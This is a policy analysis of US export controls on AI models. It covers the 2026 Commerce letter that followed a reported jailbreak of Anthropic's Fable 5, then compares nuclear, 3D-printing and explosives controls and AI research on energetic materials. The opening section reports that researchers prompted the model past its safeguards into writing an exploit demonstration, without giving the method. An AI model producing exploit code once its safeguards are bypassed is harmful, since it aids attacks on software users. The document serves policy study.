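Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

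After the government learned of the Amazon report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, and it threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

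Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It works much like a catch-all control. The government privately tells a company about a risk, and the company then needs a licence for something that did not require one before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concerned specific buyers who might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, and no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

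Commerce gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

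The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and only roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), so it shut off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but others could check its claim, while the government has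 not published its evidence.

On 26 June a second letter let organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised to address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement but set no criteria for doing so and offered Anthropic no hearing or appeal.

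### What would the export be?

The Commerce Department could be trying to control the model's weights, particular answers it gives, or any use of the running model. Rozenshtein separates these three possibilities because the legal arguments for each are very different.

A model's weights are the simplest case, because lawyers broadly agree that handing them over would probably count as a release of technology. But Fable's weights never leave the servers it runs on, so a control on the weights alone would affect hardly anyone except foreign employees who work with them directly.

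Using the model is much harder to classify as an export. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* starts with users inside the United States, where the deemed export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because such access does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code.

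When a model answers a user in another country, the answer crosses the border. That meets the transmission requirement in the American definition of an export, but only text is transmitted. The Commerce Department would have to show either that the text is controlled or that the model was somehow transmitted with it.

Commerce's record makes the second claim hard to defend. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The vote suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, though it does not prove that they were right.

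The government would probably point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the replies. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, then giving access is a little like giving away the model. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to a program's object code, which the deemed export rule excludes even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. The analogy is good but incomplete, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports, and a company that sends a foreign customer a copy of object code has still exported software.

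Controlling particular answers has a firmer legal basis. The legal definition of technology does not require a human author, and Rozenshtein argues that it could cover dangerous output from a model. The government could then defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, on the grounds that if the filters do not reliably stop dangerous answers, the only way to keep foreigners from getting them is to block their access to the model.

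The Harvard essay raises two objections. The first is that the letter named the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop. Commerce could meet this objection by drafting a better letter. The second is that answers nobody has asked for yet are only potential, which takes the argument back to what BIS said in 2016. This objection is harder to get around, because any ban on access has to be imposed before the models give those answers.

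The letter's stated grounds also fit its scope poorly, because the military-intelligence regulation deals with a defined set of countries but the letter applied equally to Canadians. Four House members, two from each party, asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded Commerce's authority. Commerce lifted the requirement a week later, so a court may never rule on that argument.

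Sanctions law might not have worked better. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so a government can regulate a service without calling it an export of technology. But the statute behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

### What officials told Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that the assessment was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

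Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. This matters for nuclear-relevant materials because much of the government's technical knowledge of them is in the Energy Department and its laboratories. Commerce could restrict a materials model without asking them, or fail to restrict one that would have worried them.

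Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked what would happen if the next company did not cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### The voluntary framework

He was referring to companies that stay outside an officially voluntary framework. In an executive order of 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

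*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank criticizes the administration, but events support much of its argument. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model more widely only after officials approved the wider launch in July. OpenAI could have refused, but what had just happened to Anthropic may have discouraged it.

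The administration finished the framework around the beginning of August and has not published it. Stanciuc (2026) says in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that it is meant to test advanced models' hacking abilities. It is unclear whether the framework covers other capabilities. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it applied to and who had been allowed to read it.

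The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found were exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). They include the seven-page framework itself and 28 messages to AI laboratories about which trusted partners could have early access to a model. A company building a materials model therefore cannot look up whether the government expects to see the model first.

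### What the precedent means for a model that designs materials

Suppose an American company offers a materials-design model online, and a user abroad asks it for a wear-resistant ceramic. The model returns a full synthesis plan for the version of Sample 214 with a density of 3.9, which the invented control list covers. Under the ordinary rules, that answer is probably an export of controlled technology, just as it would be if an engineer had e-mailed it, whether or not access to the model is also an export.

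The June letter matters for the original density of 4.2, which the list does not cover, because Commerce could use a similar letter to require a licence for the model whether or not its answers concern listed items. Commerce might even have a better case than it had against Anthropic. Just Security describes the "is informed" power as one for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and a model that is good at designing nuclear-relevant materials is closer to that purpose than one that finds software bugs. A letter naming particular foreign customers would also be closer to how Commerce has used the power before. For nuclear work, the Energy Department's Part 810 rules already cover assistance as well as technology, so the argument over what counts as a release would matter less.

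A specialised design service might also find it easier to comply. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and it could not sort them by nationality in an evening. A specialised service might have a few hundred customers, mostly companies and universities that signed contracts, so it could probably check who they are and keep serving those that do not need a licence.

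The danger would be harder to prove for a model that designs materials than in the hacking case, where Anthropic and the government could rerun the Amazon test on a computer and see whether the exploit worked. Checking a predicted material can take weeks in a laboratory, so the Commerce Department would have to act on the prediction or wait for the lab results.

As a precedent, the letter is also limited to foreign nationals. An American in Ohio who asks the same model for the same ceramic has exported nothing, whatever he plans to do with it. Export law applies to him only once he sends the answer or the material abroad, or releases controlled technology to a foreign national.

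### Open-weight and foreign models

Everything Commerce did in June depended on Anthropic running the models on servers it could control. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model themselves. The developer then can't check who is using the model or cut off their access.

The law is also less helpful for open-weight models. American export rules exempt software that its owner has made widely available, an exception that the Harvard essay connects to the constitutional protection of free speech. According to the essay, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on this exception for Fable. That seems a stretch, since the public could use Fable but never had a copy, but the exception fits an open-weight model well. Commerce could perhaps send a letter before such a model is published, while the developer still holds the only copy. It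 would first have to know that the model was coming, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out when the government previewed its framework.

A foreign model may be entirely outside American jurisdiction. The January 2025 rule would have covered some foreign weights based on the chips used to produce them, but that provision was dropped with the rest of the rule. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that reproduced Fable's exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests, and Commerce had no equivalent way to cut off access to it. The four House members had raised the same issue with Lutnick, asking whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the capability that worried him.

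An official considering a letter about a materials model would also need to ask whether a downloadable model can do nearly the same design work. If one can, restricting the American service burdens its customers considerably and delays a weapons programme very little. If the American model is well ahead, a restriction could delay the programme, perhaps by months, until others catch up. After that, a government would have to rely on controlling the ingredients, equipment and computing power the programme still needs to buy.

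## What do nuclear-relevant materials and 3D printing show about the limits of item controls?

Controls on ingredients and equipment can stay effective longer against better software when the controlled items are harder to replace. No design program can find an alternative to enriched uranium. But governments control many other nuclear-relevant materials and parts for how well they do a particular job, and something else might one day do the same job. Around 2015, specialists feared that 3D printing would undermine controls on nuclear equipment, and enough time has passed to compare their expectations with what happened.

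### Nuclear material and other controlled materials

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, whose atoms can sustain a fast chain reaction. Natural uranium is unsuitable because less than 1% of it is uranium-235, the form that splits readily. A country can enrich the uranium, raising the share of uranium-235, or it can breed plutonium from uranium in a reactor and chemically separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. Both routes require mined uranium and large, expensive plants. Where safeguards apply, they cover the material at every step.

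The other nuclear-relevant materials, such as heavy water and graphite for reactors or certain very strong metals for enrichment machines, contain no fissile material. Heavy water and reactor graphite are on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list, while metals with many civilian uses are on its dual-use list. Inspectors do not normally track such metals after delivery, so a government has most of its influence before the sale.

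New materials are most likely to make the control entries for structural materials outdated, because strength and resistance to corrosion depend on how atoms are arranged. Programs such as GNoME search for new arrangements, which can make a material stronger or a better conductor but don't change its nuclei. Whether an atom is fissile depends on its nucleus. A new compound of plutonium would still contain plutonium, and the trigger list would still cover it. The controls on heavy water and graphite are also partly protected, because the usefulness of these materials in a reactor depends mainly on how their nuclei interact with neutrons.

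### Why nuclear material is the main barrier

Many analysts consider access to fissile material the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. *Radiological and Nuclear Security in A Global Context* (2010) concluded that the technical knowledge was already in the open literature, so the main safeguard was keeping people away from the material. That probably overstates what documents can teach, given how much the Manhattan Project's physicists had to learn by doing. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) rated the risk of AI widening access to nuclear weapons lower than the risk for chemical and biological weapons, mainly because nuclear material is so hard to acquire.

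Producing the material is also the step outsiders are most likely to notice. Allison and Herzog point out that the final work on a weapon can take place in small laboratories, while enrichment and plutonium separation need large facilities or give off detectable emissions. Governments have therefore long focused their monitoring on production.

Better design software does not remove this obstacle by itself, because a state with an excellent plan for an enrichment plant still has to build the plant, supply it with uranium and keep it running. A small group would be unlikely to try. According to a SIPRI paper on 3D printing, policymakers usually assume that such a group would steal or divert a small amount of material instead of taking on the "massive industrial enterprise" of making it. Design software would not help much with theft.

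Allison and Herzog nevertheless see an indirect route, in which language models could advise a state's engineers on producing nuclear material and 3D printers could make parts that the state would otherwise have to buy abroad. This would make it easier to get equipment for processing uranium, though not the uranium itself. How much this matters depends partly on what printers can make.

### The warnings about 3D printing

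A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a powder, liquid or filament. *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment* (Grand-Clément and Selmer Reinertsen, 2026), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes four steps. A designer models the object on a computer. Software divides the model into layers and sets the instructions for making each one. The printer builds the object, and workers clean it, treat it and check its quality. The file that the printer follows, called a build file, can contain both the shape of a part and the instructions for making it.

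Volpe and Kroenig (2015), in *3-D Printing the Bomb?*, described getting the specialised components as one of the hardest tasks in a nuclear weapons programme. Attempts to buy them tend to alert other governments. They argued that a country with a printer and the right files could make many of these components "quickly, with little technical skill, and at low cost", and hide the work more easily than in a conventional factory. They accepted that most of this had not happened yet, and wanted governments to update the control regimes before it did.

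In the same year, Grant Christopher, then at King's College London, published an article on the challenge 3D printing poses to nuclear export controls. Christopher recommended controls on one class of metal printer and on printers and materials for critical missile parts. Christopher still considered it an open question how likely anyone was to use ordinary commercial printers to get round the controls, and then outlined a project to assess this in *Use of 3D Printing to Bypass Nuclear Export Controls* (2016).

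Much of the concern was that 3D printing could bypass border controls. PNNL explained that someone can scan an object in one country and someone else can download the file and print the object in another, so the object never passes through customs. A 2018 Carnegie Endowment commentary predicted that the spread of printing through the nuclear industry over the following decade could let illicit networks thwart export controls.

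### The sceptics' reply

Nelson (2015) replied to Volpe and Kroenig within weeks in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation*. Nelson agreed that printing was changing proliferation but thought that conventional weapons were the more immediate problem. A printed nuclear component would need a lot of finishing by experts, using methods that were still in development. It was also hard to give printed metal the same properties as conventionally made metal. The printer would need a feedstock, the raw material it builds with, which Nelson believed the existing control lists already covered.

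The most detailed study of the controls is *The Challenge of Emerging Technologies to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Brockmann and Kelley, 2018). Kelley had managed centrifuge work at an American weapons laboratory and later led IAEA inspections in Iraq and Libya. Brockmann and Kelley concluded that 3D printing was not developed enough to help anyone make the core of a nuclear weapon, and that its uses in enrichment equipment were limited. A licensing official told them that nuclear or missile parts with very fine tolerances would always need finishing on a machine tool that governments already control. If so, a state that avoided one control by printing a part would still need a controlled machine tool to finish it.

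A build file also contains a design made for somebody else's programme. Brockmann and Kelley expected that a recipient with different materials or machines would need the skill to redesign the part. The SIPRI paper on 3D printing argues that developing a new production technology makes the job harder for a small group that wants only one or a few devices.

The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. A 2017 post on the PRIF Blog, from a German peace research institute, observed that no one thought a complete weapon could be printed with the technology of the time, but that the technology still deserved careful watching.

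The sceptics partly disagreed about feedstock. Brockmann and Kelley found that many control-list entries for metals and powders were written for older production methods. A considerable share of the feedstocks on sale in 2018 that could be used in weapons were not on the lists. Feedstock controls were therefore a weaker safeguard than Nelson had suggested, though they still covered some of the most specialised materials.

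Nelson did not dispute that files are hard to control. In 2013 the US State Department told a Texas organisation to take down its files for a printable handgun. People had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and copies remained on file-sharing sites.

### What the control bodies agreed, and what they rejected

The control bodies had started discussing the subject well before the 2015 articles. One of their expert groups heard its first presentation on 3D printing in 2010. The discussions are confidential, but Brockmann and Kelley were able to reconstruct several proposals:

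| Year | Body | What the entry would cover | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | MTCR and Wassenaar Arrangement | Printers with a controlled atmosphere, set up for certain sensitive materials (proposed by Australia) | Rejected |
| 2015 | Wassenaar Arrangement | One type of metal powder, defined by its composition and particle size (France) | Not adopted |
| 2016 | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Certain metal printers above a set size (France) | Rejected |
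| 2016 | Wassenaar Arrangement | Printers for certain gas turbine parts | Adopted |

The rejected printer proposals were all weak because they relied on a measurable feature to separate worrying printers from harmless ones, and the market kept changing. By 2018 most commercial metal printers had a controlled atmosphere as standard. Brockmann and Kelley therefore thought the missile regime had been right to reject Australia's entry, which would have produced far too many licence applications. Critics of France's proposed size limit likewise expected it to become outdated.

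Controlling printers by their design purpose did not work either, because few would meet the missile regime's narrow definition of "specially designed". Manufacturers want printers that can make almost anything, and a machine that prints titanium parts for missiles may also print dental implants.

The entry that succeeded in 2016 was very narrow. The Wassenaar members wanted to stop buyers from using these printers in place of equipment already on the list. They did not think the printers were unusually dangerous.

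Existing entries also covered some 3D printers by accident, because the printers contained listed lasers. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members raised the power threshold for certain lasers, so several lasers that printer manufacturers used no longer needed a licence. According to Brockmann and Kelley, the members had not intended this.

The missile regime has been the slowest to act. Its members had been discussing possible loopholes since 2013, and at their 2016 plenary they declared that 3D printing "poses a major challenge to international export control efforts" (SIPRI 2017). Brockmann (2021) found in *Additive Manufacturing for Missiles and Other Uncrewed Delivery Systems* that they had still not agreed on any new entry to their control list. In 2026 the list still did not mention the technology, according to Grand-Clément and Selmer Reinertsen, although some of its general wording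 could apply to it.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made consensus harder still. Fortnam (2024), in *Commerce levies controls on quantum, semiconductor tech, with new exception for partners*, reported that the war had hampered cooperation in three of the four main regimes, the ones to which Russia belongs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did agree on its turboexpander correction in 2025, but some governments acted without waiting for consensus. The UK government announced national controls on several emerging technologies, including 3D printing equipment and advanced materials, in *The Export Control Amendment Regulations 2024* (2024), and coordinated them with like-minded countries. Akin Gump's *International Unilateral Export Controls* connects this step to the impasse in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

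The United States followed in September 2024 with its own controls on printing equipment and an exception for countries with comparable rules. To support harmonising with allies, BIS cited American law, which describes multilateral controls as the most effective. According to Mondaq's *The UK Continues to Expand Its Controls on Emerging Technologies*, some of the coordination happens in an informal group called "Wassenaar Minus One". The EU's latest list also goes further than Wassenaar's. These governments can act faster without Russia, but suppliers in countries outside the group don't have to follow their rules.

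Broader controls among allies therefore came 14 years after the first briefing. The catch-all controls were available throughout, and officials often mentioned them as the way to control printers. Brockmann and Kelley found no public information on whether anyone had ever used them this way.

### What has happened since

Montgomery wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that 3D printing had increased the risk of nuclear, chemical or biological proliferation, but cited a study from 2017, so the claim is less well supported for the years since. A state that had succeeded in using 3D printing to make such weapons would also try to keep it secret. Still, the rapid spread of nuclear weapons that Volpe and Kroenig feared has not occurred.

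Montgomery also disputes the idea that printing would make a programme much harder to find. An enrichment plant full of printed machines would give off as much heat as any other. Unless a country could make its own feedstock, its orders for particular powders could alert other governments, as orders for certain metal tubes did in the past. (Such orders can mislead too. Iraq's tubes turned out to be for rockets.)

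The use of 3D printing for conventional weapons seems to have developed much as Nelson expected. Grand-Clément and Selmer Reinertsen report that criminals and terrorists have used printed guns, and that armed groups in Myanmar print small arms, munitions and drone parts. Armed forces mostly print components and spares rather than whole weapon systems. The limits on wider use are similar to those the sceptics named in 2015. Quality varies between machines and batches, hidden defects are hard to find, advanced work needs skilled staff, and mass production is slower than with methods such as casting.

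These limits matter less to users who can tolerate failures, because they can do a lot with a mediocre printer. Ukraine's forces have accepted some of the drawbacks because they are at war, and the US Defense Department has relaxed its requirements for printed drone parts. Poor quality is a much bigger obstacle for an enrichment plant, which needs many machines that run reliably for a long time. AI could reduce this obstacle by helping engineers simulate a part before printing and monitor the process for defects. The Carnegie commentary's ten-year prediction runs until 2028, so it could still come true.

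### What carries over to AI-designed materials

Self-driving laboratories pose almost the same listing problem as 3D printers because both are general-purpose machines. A laboratory that makes battery powders can also make other powders, and a list entry based on the number of robots or samples per day would probably become as outdated as Australia's. Controlling equipment or software for one sensitive product, as the narrow Wassenaar entry does, seems more workable, but it misses general models, just as it misses most printers.

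Physical inputs also matter for controlling materials designed by AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that suppliers of materials and synthesis services screen orders, and that laboratories restrict purchasing by autonomous systems. These measures rely on the ingredients revealing something about the product. For 3D printing they usually did, because a printer changes a material's shape but seldom its identity. In the imaginary Morrow chamber example, a firm that printed its linings would still have to order velorite powder, and an entry for "velorite, in any form" would cover the order. But an AI system that designs Sample 214 changes the substance itself, so the velorite entry does not cover the product. It covers the firm's purchases only if velorite is one of the ingredients.

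The sceptics were right about 3D printing, but that offers only limited reassurance about new structural materials. Their argument about feedstock relied on a list of known substances, which automated discovery could make out of date. Their arguments about finishing, quality and skill hold up better, since a new ceramic still has to be made into a reliable part. The argument about inputs is as strong as ever for fissile material.

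In one respect, an AI-designed material is harder to use than a stolen build file. The file may describe a part that already works in somebody's machine, but a weapons programme would have to make and test samples of a new material to check that it behaves as predicted. Engineers also know from decades of use how listed materials behave, so a cautious programme might prefer to smuggle one.

AI models can also spread faster than printers. A manufacturer has to build and ship each metal printer, so a licensing officer can block the shipment, but anyone can copy an open-weight model in an afternoon. The response to printers took 14 years, which would span many generations of AI models. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026), a review of the field, still describes compliance with export controls as a gap that new guidelines or rules may need to fill.

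Brockmann and Kelley proposed a test for new controls that would also suit AI. They argued that governments should consider controlling a technique if it makes possible something that was otherwise impossible or extremely difficult, or if it gets round another critical barrier. Making production cheaper or more efficient does not necessarily justify a control on its own. By this test, software that finds a known type of ceramic in half the usual time would probably not warrant one. Software that found the denser version of Sample 214 might, because that ceramic outperforms velorite and no control-list entry covers it. However, officials could apply the test only once they knew what the ceramic could do.

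## How are energetic materials controlled, and what is public about AI work on them?

Anyone who makes a new explosive learns early what it can do, because they have to test its hazards before handling much of it. Energetic materials are still difficult to control, because mines, quarries, demolition firms and fireworks makers legally buy millions of tonnes of them a year, so an order for explosives is not suspicious in itself.

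Governments control energetic materials in three ways. Exporters need a licence to send them abroad, companies need one to make or store them at home, and some countries limit public purchases of precursors, the chemicals used to make homemade explosives.

### Exports, factories and shops

Export controls on explosives rest mainly on the munitions list that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement share. The UK government's version defines explosives as substances that must detonate when used in warheads, demolition and other applications. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list covers certain high explosives, and the Missile Technology Control Regime's list covers propellants. As with other listed goods, a plan for making these materials can also need an export licence.

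Domestic law applies even if nothing is exported. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and dealers of explosives need a federal licence, and other buyers need a permit. They must keep explosives in approved storage and report any theft or loss within 24 hours. Britain also licenses manufacture and storage, and most buyers need a police certificate.

The EU's precursor rules deal with people who would never apply for such a licence. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) traces them to attacks with homemade explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon between 2015 and 2019. The current regulation has applied since February 2021. It bars the public from buying, importing, possessing or using restricted precursors, according to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019), a summary of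 the law.

A country can make exceptions by licensing individuals who have a legitimate need. Officials consider the applicant's criminal record and whether a weaker product or a substitute would do. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) caps the concentration a licence can allow, on the grounds that above the cap the risk outweighs the public's "negligible legitimate use". The Commission's list of national measures records a ban in 16 member states and licensing of at least one substance in eight, and gives only the name of the law for the other three.

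Businesses can still buy restricted precursors. The seller must ask for the buyer's trade, the intended use and proof of identity for a person entitled to represent the company, then judge whether the use fits the trade. Sellers keep this information for 18 months. They and online marketplaces must report a transaction within 24 hours of deciding it is suspicious. Because the seller must identify a person who represents the company, a laboratory whose software orders ingredients still needs an employee to take responsibility for the purchase.

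It is hard to tell how well these rules work. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 45 completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025, including 11 bombings. Lone actors carried out 12 of the completed attacks, mostly with knives. One used an incendiary device, and none used a bomb. Restrictions on precursors may have contributed to this pattern, but knives are also much easier to get and use. Europol still found attackers relying on online manuals and publicly available precursors.

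### How this differs from nuclear control

No international inspectorate accounts for explosives as the IAEA does for plutonium. Each country keeps its own records, and a supplier's government usually has no right to check what happened to a delivery abroad. A 1991 convention requires manufacturers to add a detectable chemical to plastic explosives, which helps airport scanners find them but does not show how much a country has.

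A small amount of explosive can kill, and one person can misuse it without anything like an enrichment plant, so controls have to cover individual buyers as well as states.

Explosives also consist of common elements, so officials have no equivalent of enriched uranium to guard. Sellers, neighbours and the police do much more of the work. In September 2025, for example, Belgian authorities caught two young men who had tried to make explosives for an attack on a public figure, after their internet searches exposed them.

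### What happens to a substance that no list names

The three layers treat a new substance quite differently:

| Layer | What the rule covers | When it applies to a new substance |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar munitions list | Named substances, plus other explosives above set levels of performance | Once it is known to reach those levels |
| US domestic licensing | Anything whose primary or common purpose is to explode | As soon as someone makes it for that purpose |
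| EU precursor rules | Named chemicals, some only above a set concentration | After the EU adds it |

An AI system that designed a better military explosive would therefore cause less trouble for export control than Sample 214 did in the invented example. The munitions list covers a sufficiently powerful explosive whether or not anyone has named it. American domestic law is broader still. The government publishes an annual list of explosive materials but warns that the law also covers any unlisted substance that meets the legal definition. International transport rules add another check by requiring a national authority to classify a new explosive before anyone can lawfully ship it.

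The precursor rules are the most vulnerable to new chemistry. A precursor is often an ordinary product with many harmless uses, so a shop would struggle to apply a rule based on purpose. The EU regulation lets the European Commission add substances to the list itself, which is quicker than passing a new law. This power was first granted for five years from July 2019.

The European Commission is also considering a wider revision that may extend the rules to other high-risk chemicals that could be used in attacks, according to *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff* from Europalov, a Norwegian service that tracks EU law. *ProtectEU* (2025), the Commission's internal security strategy, promised a proposal in 2026. The review was still under way in February 2026.

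Drug traffickers have adapted to lists of controlled chemicals by turning to "designer precursors", close relatives of those chemicals that the lists do not name. In November 2026, two European Parliament committees voted 85 to four for draft rules that would ban designer precursors, with safeguards for legitimate research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). AI could make this kind of adaptation faster. There is less sign of such adaptation among terrorists, who still do most of their damage with simple methods, according to Europol's evidence.

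### Who is using AI on energetic materials

Several American defence and national laboratories say openly that they use machine learning in this field. Their public statements mostly cover aims and sponsors.

The broadest plan comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. In its *2026 Investment Strategy for Science and Technology* (2026), the laboratory plans to combine AI with experiments to "dramatically reduce" the time from design to deployment for new alloys, energetic materials and components. The stated purposes are to modernise the nuclear stockpile and to support energy, aerospace and other industries.

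Some of the money comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's internal research fund, which pays for exploratory work. One project is building an AI assistant to help design energetic molecules, and another aims to shorten the path from development to production and give the laboratory more manufacturing options. A third, called DarkStar, applies AI to shock waves and energetic materials. Livermore also leads ten early-stage projects in the Genesis Mission. The laboratory's *AI at LLNL* names materials discovery among the subjects, but not explosives.

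The US Army's recruitment notices reveal some of its work. The Army Research Laboratory's *Machine Learning for Energetic Materials* advertises a research project under a Defense Department supercomputing programme. In another notice, the laboratory offered several research fellowships and said machine learning had had a wide impact on chemistry but had contributed little to the study of propellants and explosives. That notice is undated, so the gap may have narrowed since.

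The Energetics Technology Center has delivered AI tools to the US Navy's centre at Indian Head and shared them with Army and Energy Department laboratories. The Texas A&M University System, which works with Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, lists AI as a theme of its energetic materials programme. The work therefore extends beyond government laboratories to contractors and universities, which normally publish more and employ more foreign researchers.

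The case for automating work with energetic materials is simpler than in battery research, because an accident can kill the people in the room. Explosives safety rules are meant to expose the fewest possible people to the least possible material for the shortest possible time. To reduce workers' exposure, the ARM Institute, a robotics consortium with more than 330 member organisations, backed a project in which a robot supervised by remote operators takes over refilling a production process. The institute chose the project because the Defense Department and industry considered the problem urgent.

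These announcements describe design software and handling robots as separate projects. Livermore's strategy comes closest to describing a pipeline from discovery to production, but only as a goal. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well any of this works, since a defence laboratory has good reasons to keep its successes and failures quiet. The public record does show that governments want this capability and are paying for it.

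### Should the research be published in full?

American policy has long favoured openness for basic science. Under NSDD-189, a directive President Reagan signed in 1985, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify whatever national security requires it to control. The Defense Department can clear a technical report for public release, or limit it to government agencies or their contractors without classifying it.

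Scientists who favour full publication can first argue that it helps safety. Chemists working on batteries or medicines sometimes make an unstable compound by accident, and they need to know the warning signs. People who design detectors, investigate bombings or clean up old munitions depend on the same knowledge.

Openness also makes mistakes easier to find. Outside chemists could challenge the A-Lab's claims because they could examine its X-ray data. If a laboratory published only its conclusions about a new explosive, outsiders could not check whether the software had misidentified the product, and others might rely on a wrong hazard assessment. Secrecy also makes recruitment harder, because young researchers need publications to build a career.

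The basic argument for restraint is that publication cannot be undone, as with the files for the printable handgun. AI strengthens this argument in one respect, because a working design tool could help someone who does not understand the chemistry, whereas a paper about explosives is most useful to a reader who already does. The European Commission already plans, in its counter-terrorism agenda *ProtectEU* (2026), to harmonise criminal penalties for illicitly creating, possessing or sharing blueprints for printed firearms.

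ETC describes energetic materials as a field with little data for machine learning, and both sides can cite this shortage. It makes each well-organised set of results unusually valuable to honest researchers, and potentially to a foreign weapons programme as well.

Publishing only part of a study can be difficult, as a case from biology shows. In 2011 two teams made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board recommended that journals leave out key details, then reversed its position in March 2012 after reviewing revised manuscripts. Officials had struggled to design a system that would give the missing details only to people who needed them. The Dutch government required one team to get an export licence before sending its paper to an American journal.

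A compromise may be easier for explosives than for the flu data, because fewer outsiders urgently need the sensitive part. Health officials around the world wanted the flu data so they could watch for dangerous mutations in wild birds. A paper on machine learning for energetic materials can explain the general method, report the errors and warn of hazards without telling readers how to make anything. A trained design model deserves more caution than the paper, because its usefulness depends less on the user's skill.

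Withholding details would probably make little difference to the attackers in Europol's report, who used knives, or manuals that were already online. It matters more for a state that has factories and chemists and wants better munitions. A few missing details might delay such a state by months, though its own laboratories could eventually work them out.

### Explosives in AI risk policies

AI developers usually write two kinds of rules about dangerous knowledge. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. A frontier safety policy describes capabilities dangerous enough to require stronger protection or a delayed release, and commits the company to test for them.

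Explosives appear mainly in AI developers' usage policies. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy prohibits developing both high-yield explosives and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the weapons threshold in its safety policy that year covered only CBRN. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required testing for biological and chemical capabilities, put nuclear and radiological risks in a category for further research, and had no separate category for explosives. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also names CBRN among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess.

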